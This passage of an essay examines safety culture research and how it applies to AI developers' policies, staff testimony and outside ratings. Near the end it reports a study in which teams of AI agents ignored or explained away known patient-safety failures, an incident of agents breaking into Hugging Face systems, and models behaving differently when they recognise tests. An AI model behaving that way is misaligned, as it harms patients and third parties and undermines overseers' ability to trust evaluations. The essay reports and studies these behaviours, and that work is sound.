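Correlations cannot show that improving a site's culture makes the site safer, so some researchers have tried changing the culture. Dov Zohar, of the Technion in Israel, reasoned that workers learn a company's real priorities from what their supervisor asks for when safety and speed conflict. A company can therefore shift its safety climate by changing how supervisors talk to workers day to day.

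*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly asked workers about recent exchanges with their supervisor. Each week the researchers told supervisors and section managers how often safety had come up. Supervisors began to talk about safety more often, while those in comparison groups did not. In the groups whose supervisors received feedback, minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and climate scores rose. In a later study of the same approach, *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, improvement continued after the intervention ended.

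Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, went further by assigning supervisors at random. According to Zohar (2014), the trial took place at a heavy manufacturing plant with 364 workers and used 14 paired work groups. Researchers phoned workers for about five minutes and recorded on a short checklist what their supervisor had last talked to them about. "This job must be completed on time" counted as a message about speed, and "Take a break if you're tired" as one about safety.

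Each supervisor in the experimental group had two private feedback sessions, six weeks apart, based on phone reports from seven to nine workers. The aim was to get supervisors to discuss safety and production together. For example, a supervisor explaining an urgent order might mention the safety rule most relevant to it, instead of ending with a general reminder to be careful. Researchers also phoned workers in the control group but gave their supervisors no feedback, so the phone calls alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

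Eight weeks after the 12-week programme, the experimental groups had better scores for climate, safety behaviour and teamwork, and their workers reported a lighter workload. Safety audit results, which did not depend on the workers' answers, also improved. The control groups stayed much the same except in safety behaviour, so the feedback may not fully explain the experimental groups' improvement on that measure. The improvements are more impressive because the plant was under heavy work demands at the time. But the study covered only one plant and few groups, the follow-up was short, and Zohar and Polachek do not list injuries among the outcomes they measured.

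In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn ran a field experiment in health care that involved senior managers and co-workers as well as supervisors. Afterwards, the intervention group scored higher than the control group on safety climate and behaviour. Within the intervention group, scores were highest among employees who had seen their work procedures improve. People may respond more to real changes than to a campaign, or those who already liked their workplace may have noticed more improvements.

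### Safety programmes in hospitals

Hospitals are a good place to test such programmes, because serious harm to patients is common enough to count. Many hospitals use leadership rounds, in which senior managers visit a ward, ask staff what worries them and try to fix it. Eric Thomas and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 23 units of one hospital to have either one visit a month for three months or no visits. Afterwards, the climate scores of the two groups did not differ significantly. Nurses in the visited units who had met a senior manager gave better scores than nurses in the control units, but they may have been more enthusiastic to begin with.

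Anita Tucker and Sara Singer (2015) tested a similar programme for 18 months in 19 randomly selected hospitals. On average, it lowered staff ratings of performance. Results were better where managers dealt with easily solved problems and where a senior manager was responsible for getting each one fixed. This fits the IAEA's warning against failing to act on self-assessment results.

Team training, which hospitals borrowed from airline crews, teaches staff to brief each other, use checklists and speak up. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) found that surgical deaths fell by 18% in 74 US veterans' hospitals that had received the training and by 7% in 34 that had not. The outcome is important and the sample is large, but the researchers did not assign hospitals to the training at random, so those that trained first may have differed in other ways.

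Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Peter Nielsen and colleagues (2007) studied more than 28,000 births at 15 hospitals and found that team training did not reduce harm to mothers and babies, although staff began emergency caesareans faster. In a trial at 31 French hospitals, Antoine Duclos and colleagues (2016) found that major complications of surgery fell from 8.8% to 5.5% of patients where teams had training. They also fell from 7.9% to 5.4% in the control hospitals, and without that comparison the training would have seemed much more effective.

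Most hospital programmes modelled on high-reliability organisations have lacked such a comparison. Cincinnati Children's Hospital trained its staff in preventing errors, investigated causes more thoroughly and shared the lessons. Stephen Muething and colleagues (2012) reported that serious safety events there fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days, a large and probably real improvement. But the hospital changed several things at once, its own staff decided which events counted as serious, and other hospitals may also have been improving at the time. So it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the five principles and how much from better procedures or extra attention.

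### Which links the evidence supports

The best-supported claim about change is that feedback to supervisors can improve safety climate and safety audit results within months. The evidence is a small randomised trial and earlier experiments with similar results. There is less evidence that such programmes reduce injuries, and it covers minor injuries. The randomised trials of team training in hospitals found no clear reduction in patient harm.

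Climate scores track injuries and ordinary operating trouble, with typical correlations of −0.2 to −0.4 for groups and whole sites. The scores are therefore useful for comparing many sites but poor for judging one. Suppose a programme raises a site's climate score by half a standard deviation, and that the −0.24 correlation with later injuries is entirely causal. The site's injury rate would then fall by 0.12 of a standard deviation, which would move an average site ahead of only about 55% of the others. An improvement this small may still be worth having if it takes no more than a few phone calls and two meetings with each supervisor.

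None of these studies establishes a link between survey scores and reactor accidents or refinery explosions, because such accidents are too rare for the studies to detect one. The case for working on culture to prevent them depends on accident investigations and on the assumption that these accidents share causes with the leaks, shutdowns and errors that happen often enough for researchers to count.

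## How the ideas entered AI developers' policies and the rules that bind them

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), an early attempt to apply research on high-reliability organisations to AI, dealt with the people who use AI systems. Dietterich argued that wherever an error could be catastrophic, the people and the AI system together have to work as a high-reliability organisation, and that nobody should deploy the system if they can't. At 15 public events, for example, face recognition helped the South Wales police find 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. Staff with time to check each alarm could cope with that, but an officer wearing a body camera and facing an armed suspect could not. Dietterich also wanted AI systems to monitor the human team for complacency and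 overconfidence, and to have the power to halt operations.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) listed accidents inside organisations as one of four sources of catastrophic AI risk, along with malicious use, competitive races and AI systems that escape human control. It warned that a developer with a weak safety culture might leak a dangerous model, neglect safety research or suppress its own staff's concerns. Most of its remedies, such as audits, several layers of defence and better information security, are things a company can buy or set up, which is easier than changing its habits.

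*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applied to AI Leveson's point that reliability and safety are different. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. Tesla's first statement stressed that drivers must stay engaged. US investigators found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, and that the system was never designed to recognise a crossing lorry. Engineers who only checked each component against its specification would have missed the problem. Similarly, an AI model can pass all its tests and still do harm because of how people use it.

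Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drew six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not learned. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave operators or users to take the blame. In one of their cases, a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and its risk department then changed the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers started a run that destroyed it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by changing a safety test because it gave a worrying result.

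Kroll and colleagues also warn against treating culture as something managers can install. They argue that letting people raise concerns achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat those concerns as decisive.

*Reflections on safety*, by a former spacecraft test engineer, compares the race to train AI models with NASA's launch schedule and recommends learning from SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy set up in 1963 after the submarine Thresher sank. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since, but it did lose the Scorpion in 1968. The engineer leaves the Scorpion out of the programme's record because schedule pressure had kept it from being certified. Kroll and colleagues include it and point to an overhaul that the Navy had cut short. Investigators never established for certain why the Scorpion sank, so its loss is weak evidence for the programme.

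Companies can also act together. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager draw eight lessons from voluntary safety initiatives in aviation and nuclear power. They make two recommendations to national regulators and five to AI consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded. They argue that such consortia can use their members' expertise and resources to deal with new risks. INPO-style peer review may be the hardest part of the nuclear example to copy. American power companies mostly served separate regions in 1979, so they lost little by letting each other's engineers inspect their plants, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely.

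### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, or in another way. The code's safety chapter applies only to a "small number" of companies, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for these models on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

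Measure 8.3 is the part closest to safety culture. In it, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, companies promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". The measure gives seven examples of indicators:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about serious risks.
- People who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
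- "Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns", know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
- The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year.
- It does not retaliate against people who take information about serious risks to the authorities.

Staff surveys are therefore optional. The list ends with "and/or", so a company could point to other indicators and never run a survey. If it does run one, the measure does not specify how often, what response rate it needs or who should see the results. A survey limited to the suggested topics could also leave out production pressure and managers' commitment to safety, which was the largest factor in the survey of US nuclear plants. The indicator about reporting channels is better because it treats frequent reports as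 a good sign, which Edmondson's work on nursing units supports.

The code is more specific about who does what. A company can satisfy the code's rules on responsibility by giving a board committee oversight of the risks and appointing a senior executive, who does not also run research or products, to monitor them. It also needs someone, such as a head of internal audit, to check that the system works. This role resembles that of the internal safety unit INSAG recommended in 1991. The company's leaders must also check whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety tests and training runs draw on the same supply.

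Companies must tell the European authorities within two days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten for a death. Their reports must include any patterns that may be connected to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". But companies do not have to report a near miss on its own, so the authorities may learn about early warnings only after something serious has happened.

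### California's rules on internal reporting

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, specifies how large AI developers must handle employees' reports. A developer must let certain employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Each month, it must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in a report.

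The monthly update should make people more willing to report again. But these rights cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices something odd would have to rely on the company's own policy or on general whistleblower law. The lowest-ranking sailor on the deck of a Navy carrier, by contrast, could halt flight operations.

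According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company safety frameworks were a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. So when a company's policy agrees with the law, that is weak evidence that either is right, much like the agreement between the nuclear industry's lists of traits.

### What the companies have written

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, lets any employee report a possible breach of the policy, anonymously or by name. Employees can choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who made the report from retaliation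 and tell the board every quarter about all such reports, including those it could not substantiate. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

Anthropic also shares its full Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with at least 200 employees. Staff outside the team that wrote a report can then notice if the public version leaves out something important. Until July, the policy required Anthropic to show the full reports to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now get a version with minimal redactions, a change Anthropic attributed to secrecy and the company's growth.

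The company reviews its own compliance regularly and commissions an outside review about once a year. The outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A similar reviewer at NASA in 1985 might have caught the launch constraints that Marshall failed to report to higher management. But the reviewer would also have found that engineers had followed procedure when they recorded, studied and formally accepted the O-ring damage.

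In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

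At OpenAI, the board committee that oversees safety decisions can also halt a release, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The committee's chair testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice. A separate policy on raising concerns lets employees report possible breaches of the Preparedness Framework.

In its framework for regulators, OpenAI lists employee reports among the ways it detects safety incidents. Investigators look for the root cause, and the company "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record what it has learned. The IAEA, by contrast, describes learning from events as a routine part of a strong safety culture.

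In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left internal councils to approve the company's response to a dangerous capability.

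Companies can rewrite all these documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A company may have good reasons for such a change, but employees who see a rule disappear when it becomes inconvenient may conclude that the other rules are also negotiable.

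### The nuclear model beside the AI texts

The table compares the main elements of the nuclear model with these documents.

| Element of the nuclear model | Written counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff independent of production | EU code: an executive who monitors risk but does not run research or products | The power to overrule those who do |
| Enough resources | EU code: staff, money, information and computing power suited to the risk | A minimum, or a measure such as overdue safety work |
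| Raising concerns | Anonymous reporting under SB 53 and at Anthropic | In SB 53, reporting rights for staff outside safety roles |
| Stopping when unsure | A board committee at OpenAI can halt a release; an officer at Anthropic approves relevant decisions | In Anthropic's governance rules, a right for ordinary staff to halt work |
| Cautious decisions | OpenAI: no release above the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks | At Anthropic, an unconditional promise to pause |
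| Learning from near misses | EU code: near-miss data in reports on serious incidents | A duty to report near misses on their own |
| Questioning attitude | EU code: staff can challenge decisions | A check on whether challenges ever change a decision |
| Regular self-assessment of culture | EU code: an anonymous survey, as an optional example | A schedule, interviews, observation and a duty to share the results |
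| Independent assessment of culture | Anthropic: a yearly outside review of procedures | Outsiders who study habits and assumptions |

The largest gaps are in the last two rows. The AI documents contain many rules that a good culture would help people follow, but nothing like the IAEA's requirement that senior managers regularly assess the culture.

Cost is a poor reason for an AI developer to skip a safety culture self-assessment. The 400 person-days in the IAEA's sample plan would come to about one working hour per employee at a developer with 3,000 employees. A company of that size would probably need a larger study, but even several times as much work would cost little compared with delaying a release.

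### Does the model fit AI developers?

Sceptics doubt that AI developers should copy the nuclear model. Safety culture depends on knowing how much attention an issue deserves, and AI researchers disagree about which dangers are real, whereas nuclear engineers broadly agree on what a serious reactor accident is and how one could happen. OpenAI and Anthropic admit the difficulty. OpenAI wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has become dangerous.

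But older industries also faced hazards they did not understand. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger of a cold launch, and nobody at Chernobyl knew what the emergency rods could do. Culture arguably matters more when knowledge is incomplete, because people have fewer reliable rules to follow. An assessor who knows little about AI risk can still find out whether people's doubts reach the person making the decision, but would have trouble judging whether those doubts were justified, which is easier at a reactor.

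The cautious choice is also less clear for an AI developer than for a reactor operator. An operator who is unsure can usually shut a reactor down without making other reactors more dangerous. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This could be true of a long pause, but any competitor can make the same argument about the others. It is also a weak reason not to stop a training run for a day to investigate a strange result.

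Slow feedback is another difficulty. Flight deck crews learned within moments whether a setting was right, while an AI developer may not find out for years that it misjudged a model, and by then it will have replaced the model several times. Checklists and drills work best for dangers that people have met before. Nuclear operators have much the same problem, and they rely on near misses and simulations. Kroll and colleagues recommend similar exercises for AI, such as a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the likely reasons. AI developers have the advantage that people use their models so often that small failures are easy to collect. It is uncertain whether these have the same causes as large failures, just as it is uncertain whether chemical spills have the same causes as explosions.

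Developers may also be less attentive because the harm would mostly fall on other people. Pilots travel with their passengers, and the refinery workers at Texas City were among those most at risk. An engineer who trains an AI model takes no such personal risk, but neither did the managers who approved the Challenger launch, the planners who were on land when they broke the rules at Snorre, or BP's executives in London. The objection is a good argument for outside pressure on AI developers, such as inspections and legal liability. Self-assessment could still be useful but would probably not be enough.

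AI companies also took many of their norms from start-ups, which prize speed, and from universities, where few researchers have had to think of their work as dangerous. Kroll and colleagues reply that the technology industry has already built one demanding safety discipline of its own, called site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running. Managers agree in advance on an error budget, which is the amount of failure they will accept. If a service has to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, the team delays new features until the service is stable again. Managers can overrule this, but the process is deliberately demanding and includes a written review afterwards.

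This shows that a fast-moving software company can accept a rule that delays its own products, but the parallel is limited in two ways. Downtime happens often, is easy to measure and costs the company money directly. The rule also aims to allow the right amount of failure, which is a bad way to deal with a catastrophe. Kroll and colleagues accept both limits and think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

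Finally, a company may adopt practices for show. If a checklist does not suit the work, people will learn to tick the boxes without thinking, as they did at Texas City, and may carry the habit to checks that matter. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect because others could tell the dissent was not genuine. They recommend giving critics independence, information and real influence over decisions. A staff survey could easily become a ritual too, especially if a company ran it mainly to show regulators that it had a healthy risk culture.

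These dangers are a reason to assess culture properly. An assessor can ask when somebody last delayed a release, who objected and what happened to that person. A company that has adopted its safety practices for show will struggle to give good answers.

### AI agents and diffusion of responsibility

AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, now do much of the work at these companies. This creates a fairly new difficulty, because staff surveys do not include agents, even though teams of them can develop problems that closely resemble those of human organisations.

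In November 2026, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, each team with one project manager and eight programmers (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers deliberately made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

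Teams of agents usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two most capable models and no more than about 5 for the two weakest. However, the gap did not always grow with capability. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

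To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' logs. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it failed to detect sick patients. When they did discover it, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Social scientists call this diffusion of responsibility. On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, only 4 points of that difference remained.

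They then tried ways to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Putting one agent in charge of safety and allowing it to change any part of the software worked better. Combining this with a written safety specification from the project manager was the most reliable approach.

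The nuclear lists of traits begin with the individual's responsibility for safety, but in these teams, making everyone responsible worked less well than giving one agent both the duty and the power to act. INSAG also asked for clearly defined responsibilities, and on this evidence that may be more useful advice for agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and two of the researchers work for Anthropic. The AI that read the logs was given each run's outcome, which may have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The researchers could not assign teams at random to notice a problem or miss it, so the analysis does not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. On the news task, this diffusion explained part of the gap for only one model. An agent that keeps to its own job may be doing what its developers want, because agents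 that take too much initiative can cause other kinds of harm.

An AI model could answer a staff survey, but its answers would at best show its stated values. An agent might truthfully report that it would fix a dangerous fault, then leave the fault alone when it was part of another agent's job. Observation is more promising, because agents leave detailed logs that an assessor can read in full. Anthropic plans to do some of this as its models become able to automate AI research, by logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by both people and AI systems. This plan is close to what Dietterich proposed in 2018, but it doesn't include the power to halt operations, as his proposal did.

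Anthropic also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, so agents, like people, might behave differently when observed. A model that reviews the logs of its own work may miss the same problems it missed while doing the work, much as a plant's own staff may share the plant's assumptions.

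## What staff and outside assessors report about AI developers

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a safety culture self-assessment or a staff safety survey. A news search and a web search on 6 December 2026 found neither, though two searches could easily miss a document. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has looked more widely. Its standard of good practice for AI companies includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". It cited no such survey in its evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026.

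Companies may well survey their staff privately, but outsiders don't see any results. They have to rely on people who speak up, journalists and ratings of published documents.

### Leaving OpenAI

Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought their leaders put commercial growth above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

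That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate. The companies have since met some of these requests, at least on paper. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It had done so only after the press revealed how severely the company restricted criticism by former staff. By the following summer, Anthropic had published its policy too.

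David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026, explaining that the company's "culture is broken" (Milmo, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*). He argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He objected that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as AI systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*).

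Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His objection to trial and error matches one of Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organisation. But the organisations the Berkeley group studied changed their equipment slowly, so an AI developer that copied them would probably have to replace its models less often.

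Robinson also called his former colleagues smart, hard-working and trying to make good choices. This makes his criticism more believable, and his description resembles Vaughan's account of conscientious people at NASA. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These controls are useful, but they don't address the complaint that staff rush from one launch to the next. A better answer is that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

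Robinson wrote that his three and a half years at OpenAI made him one of its longest-serving employees. If most staff have been there for less time, they have little of the shared history that Schein thought a culture needs.

### Three dismissals with disputed reasons

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the July incident in which its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

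OpenAI said that the three people it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

The three deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but that the department failed to do so. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*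 (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three people who support AI whistleblowers.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. An employer may have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and people who have just lost their jobs have reasons to present themselves well. The disagreement may also be partly about what staff were allowed to share, since an employee can see a message to an outside auditor as ordinary work while a manager sees it as a leak.

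The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up even if they were justified. On 8 October the three published a letter warning that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". The three praised OpenAI's past culture despite having little reason to flatter the company. They also wrote that current employees were afraid to speak, but having left, they could have heard from only some of those employees. OpenAI could check whether staff had become less willing to speak up by comparing how many concerns they raised, and how often they contacted outside evaluators, in the months before and after October.

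### Fears among current staff

In November the news site Axios reported on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary in The New Voice of Ukraine, ordinary researchers and executives disagreed about how fast to develop AI and whether people could keep control of it. Some interviewees were confident that people could, while others thought the companies should immediately pause the training of new models. Staff accused managers of putting the AI race ahead of safety.

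They worried mainly about models that the companies use internally and have not released. These models are usually more capable than the public ones, and they may behave well in a test because they recognise it as a test. Outsiders have little chance to check such models in time. OpenAI has disclosed that outside testers finished their work on one model only after "some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to internal use.

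Twenty interviews can show that serious disagreement exists, but not how common it is. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% thought training should stop, that would still be 100 people, more than enough for an article. However, the reporters also quoted confident staff, which suggests that they did not talk only to the most worried.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said after the company's stock market debut that fast development and safety do not necessarily conflict. He promised that Anthropic would not speed up training or release until it was confident enough in its models' safety, and that it would resist pressure from business and politicians. Executives at both companies also defend their pace by citing possible medical and scientific advances and the danger of China overtaking the United States.

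There is some evidence of openness at Anthropic. In September Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, wrote publicly that AI might destroy humanity within a decade. Amodei then published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and two months later Hubinger still had his job. But a head of research can take risks that a new recruit can't, and Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with public warnings in the same week of February. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described friction around Anthropic's flotation between staff who joined out of concern about AI and "IPO hopefuls". Staff who own shares may become less willing to support a delay that could lower the share price, or to criticise the company in public.

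*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked for their reasons, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares. The 82% figure is hard to use because the question combines three kinds of concern. Someone who once failed to mention that a chatbot got a date wrong counts the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous test result. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers. A more useful survey would cover safety alone and report the results for each company, along with how many people were invited and how many replied.

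### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is much less testimony about the other large developers, and little of it concerns dangerous models. In its evidence on Google, the Future of Life Institute lists a DeepMind engineer who says he lost his job for protesting against military work for Israel, which Google disputes. It also lists a British sales employee who said she was punished for reporting a manager's sexual remarks to clients. A judge dismissed her claims. These cases are weak evidence of how DeepMind responds when someone wants to delay a model.

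Meta obtained an emergency ruling that bars a former policy director from promoting her memoir about the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left. An AI researcher at Meta could reasonably take the case as a warning, although the memoir is not mainly about AI. At xAI, leaked documents showed that the company had asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train its model, and some employees worried about how it would use the recordings. xAI had not responded publicly by late 2025. It has said elsewhere that staff who report imminent public safety threats to the government have protection.

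The lack of public complaints about safety at these companies is not good evidence that staff are content. OpenAI may have more public critics partly because its staff are more willing to speak, just as the number of errors reported in Edmondson's nursing units depended partly on how willing staff were to report them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known outside rating of AI developers, the AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies completed. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades.

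One of the six areas, governance and accountability, includes the treatment of whistleblowers. The Institute's staff also scored each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether the policy forbids specific kinds of retaliation.

| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
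| Anthropic | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D− | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.5 |

The Institute's text also gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for that grade.

The policy scores partly measure disclosure, because a company gets 0 on any point for which the Institute found no information. Google, for example, does not publish its whistleblowing policy but scored well because it described the policy in the questionnaire. Z.ai skipped those questions and got 0. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic got 0 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but under the policy it adopted in July, reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer go to a board member.

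All nine companies scored 0 for measuring whether their reporting systems work, for instance by tracking how investigations end, how often people suffer retaliation and whether those who report are satisfied. All nine also scored 0 for checking on employees in the year after a report, when retaliation might occur. A self-assessment would cover similar questions. A company that has the figures could improve its score just by publishing them.

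The experts found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies. Meta's policy score is close to Google's, for instance, but the experts marked Meta down for enforcing its agreement against the former director. They also criticised OpenAI because its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group on releases, and Google DeepMind because it was unclear which body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' consent.

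The Institute admits that its method may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also had to assume that companies' official statements were true. Its evidence ends in early June, before the Hugging Face incident and the dismissals at OpenAI. The Institute is not a neutral judge, since one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The grades are a reasonable guide to what companies promise and disclose, but a B for governance doesn't mean that an engineer at Anthropic could easily stop a training run.

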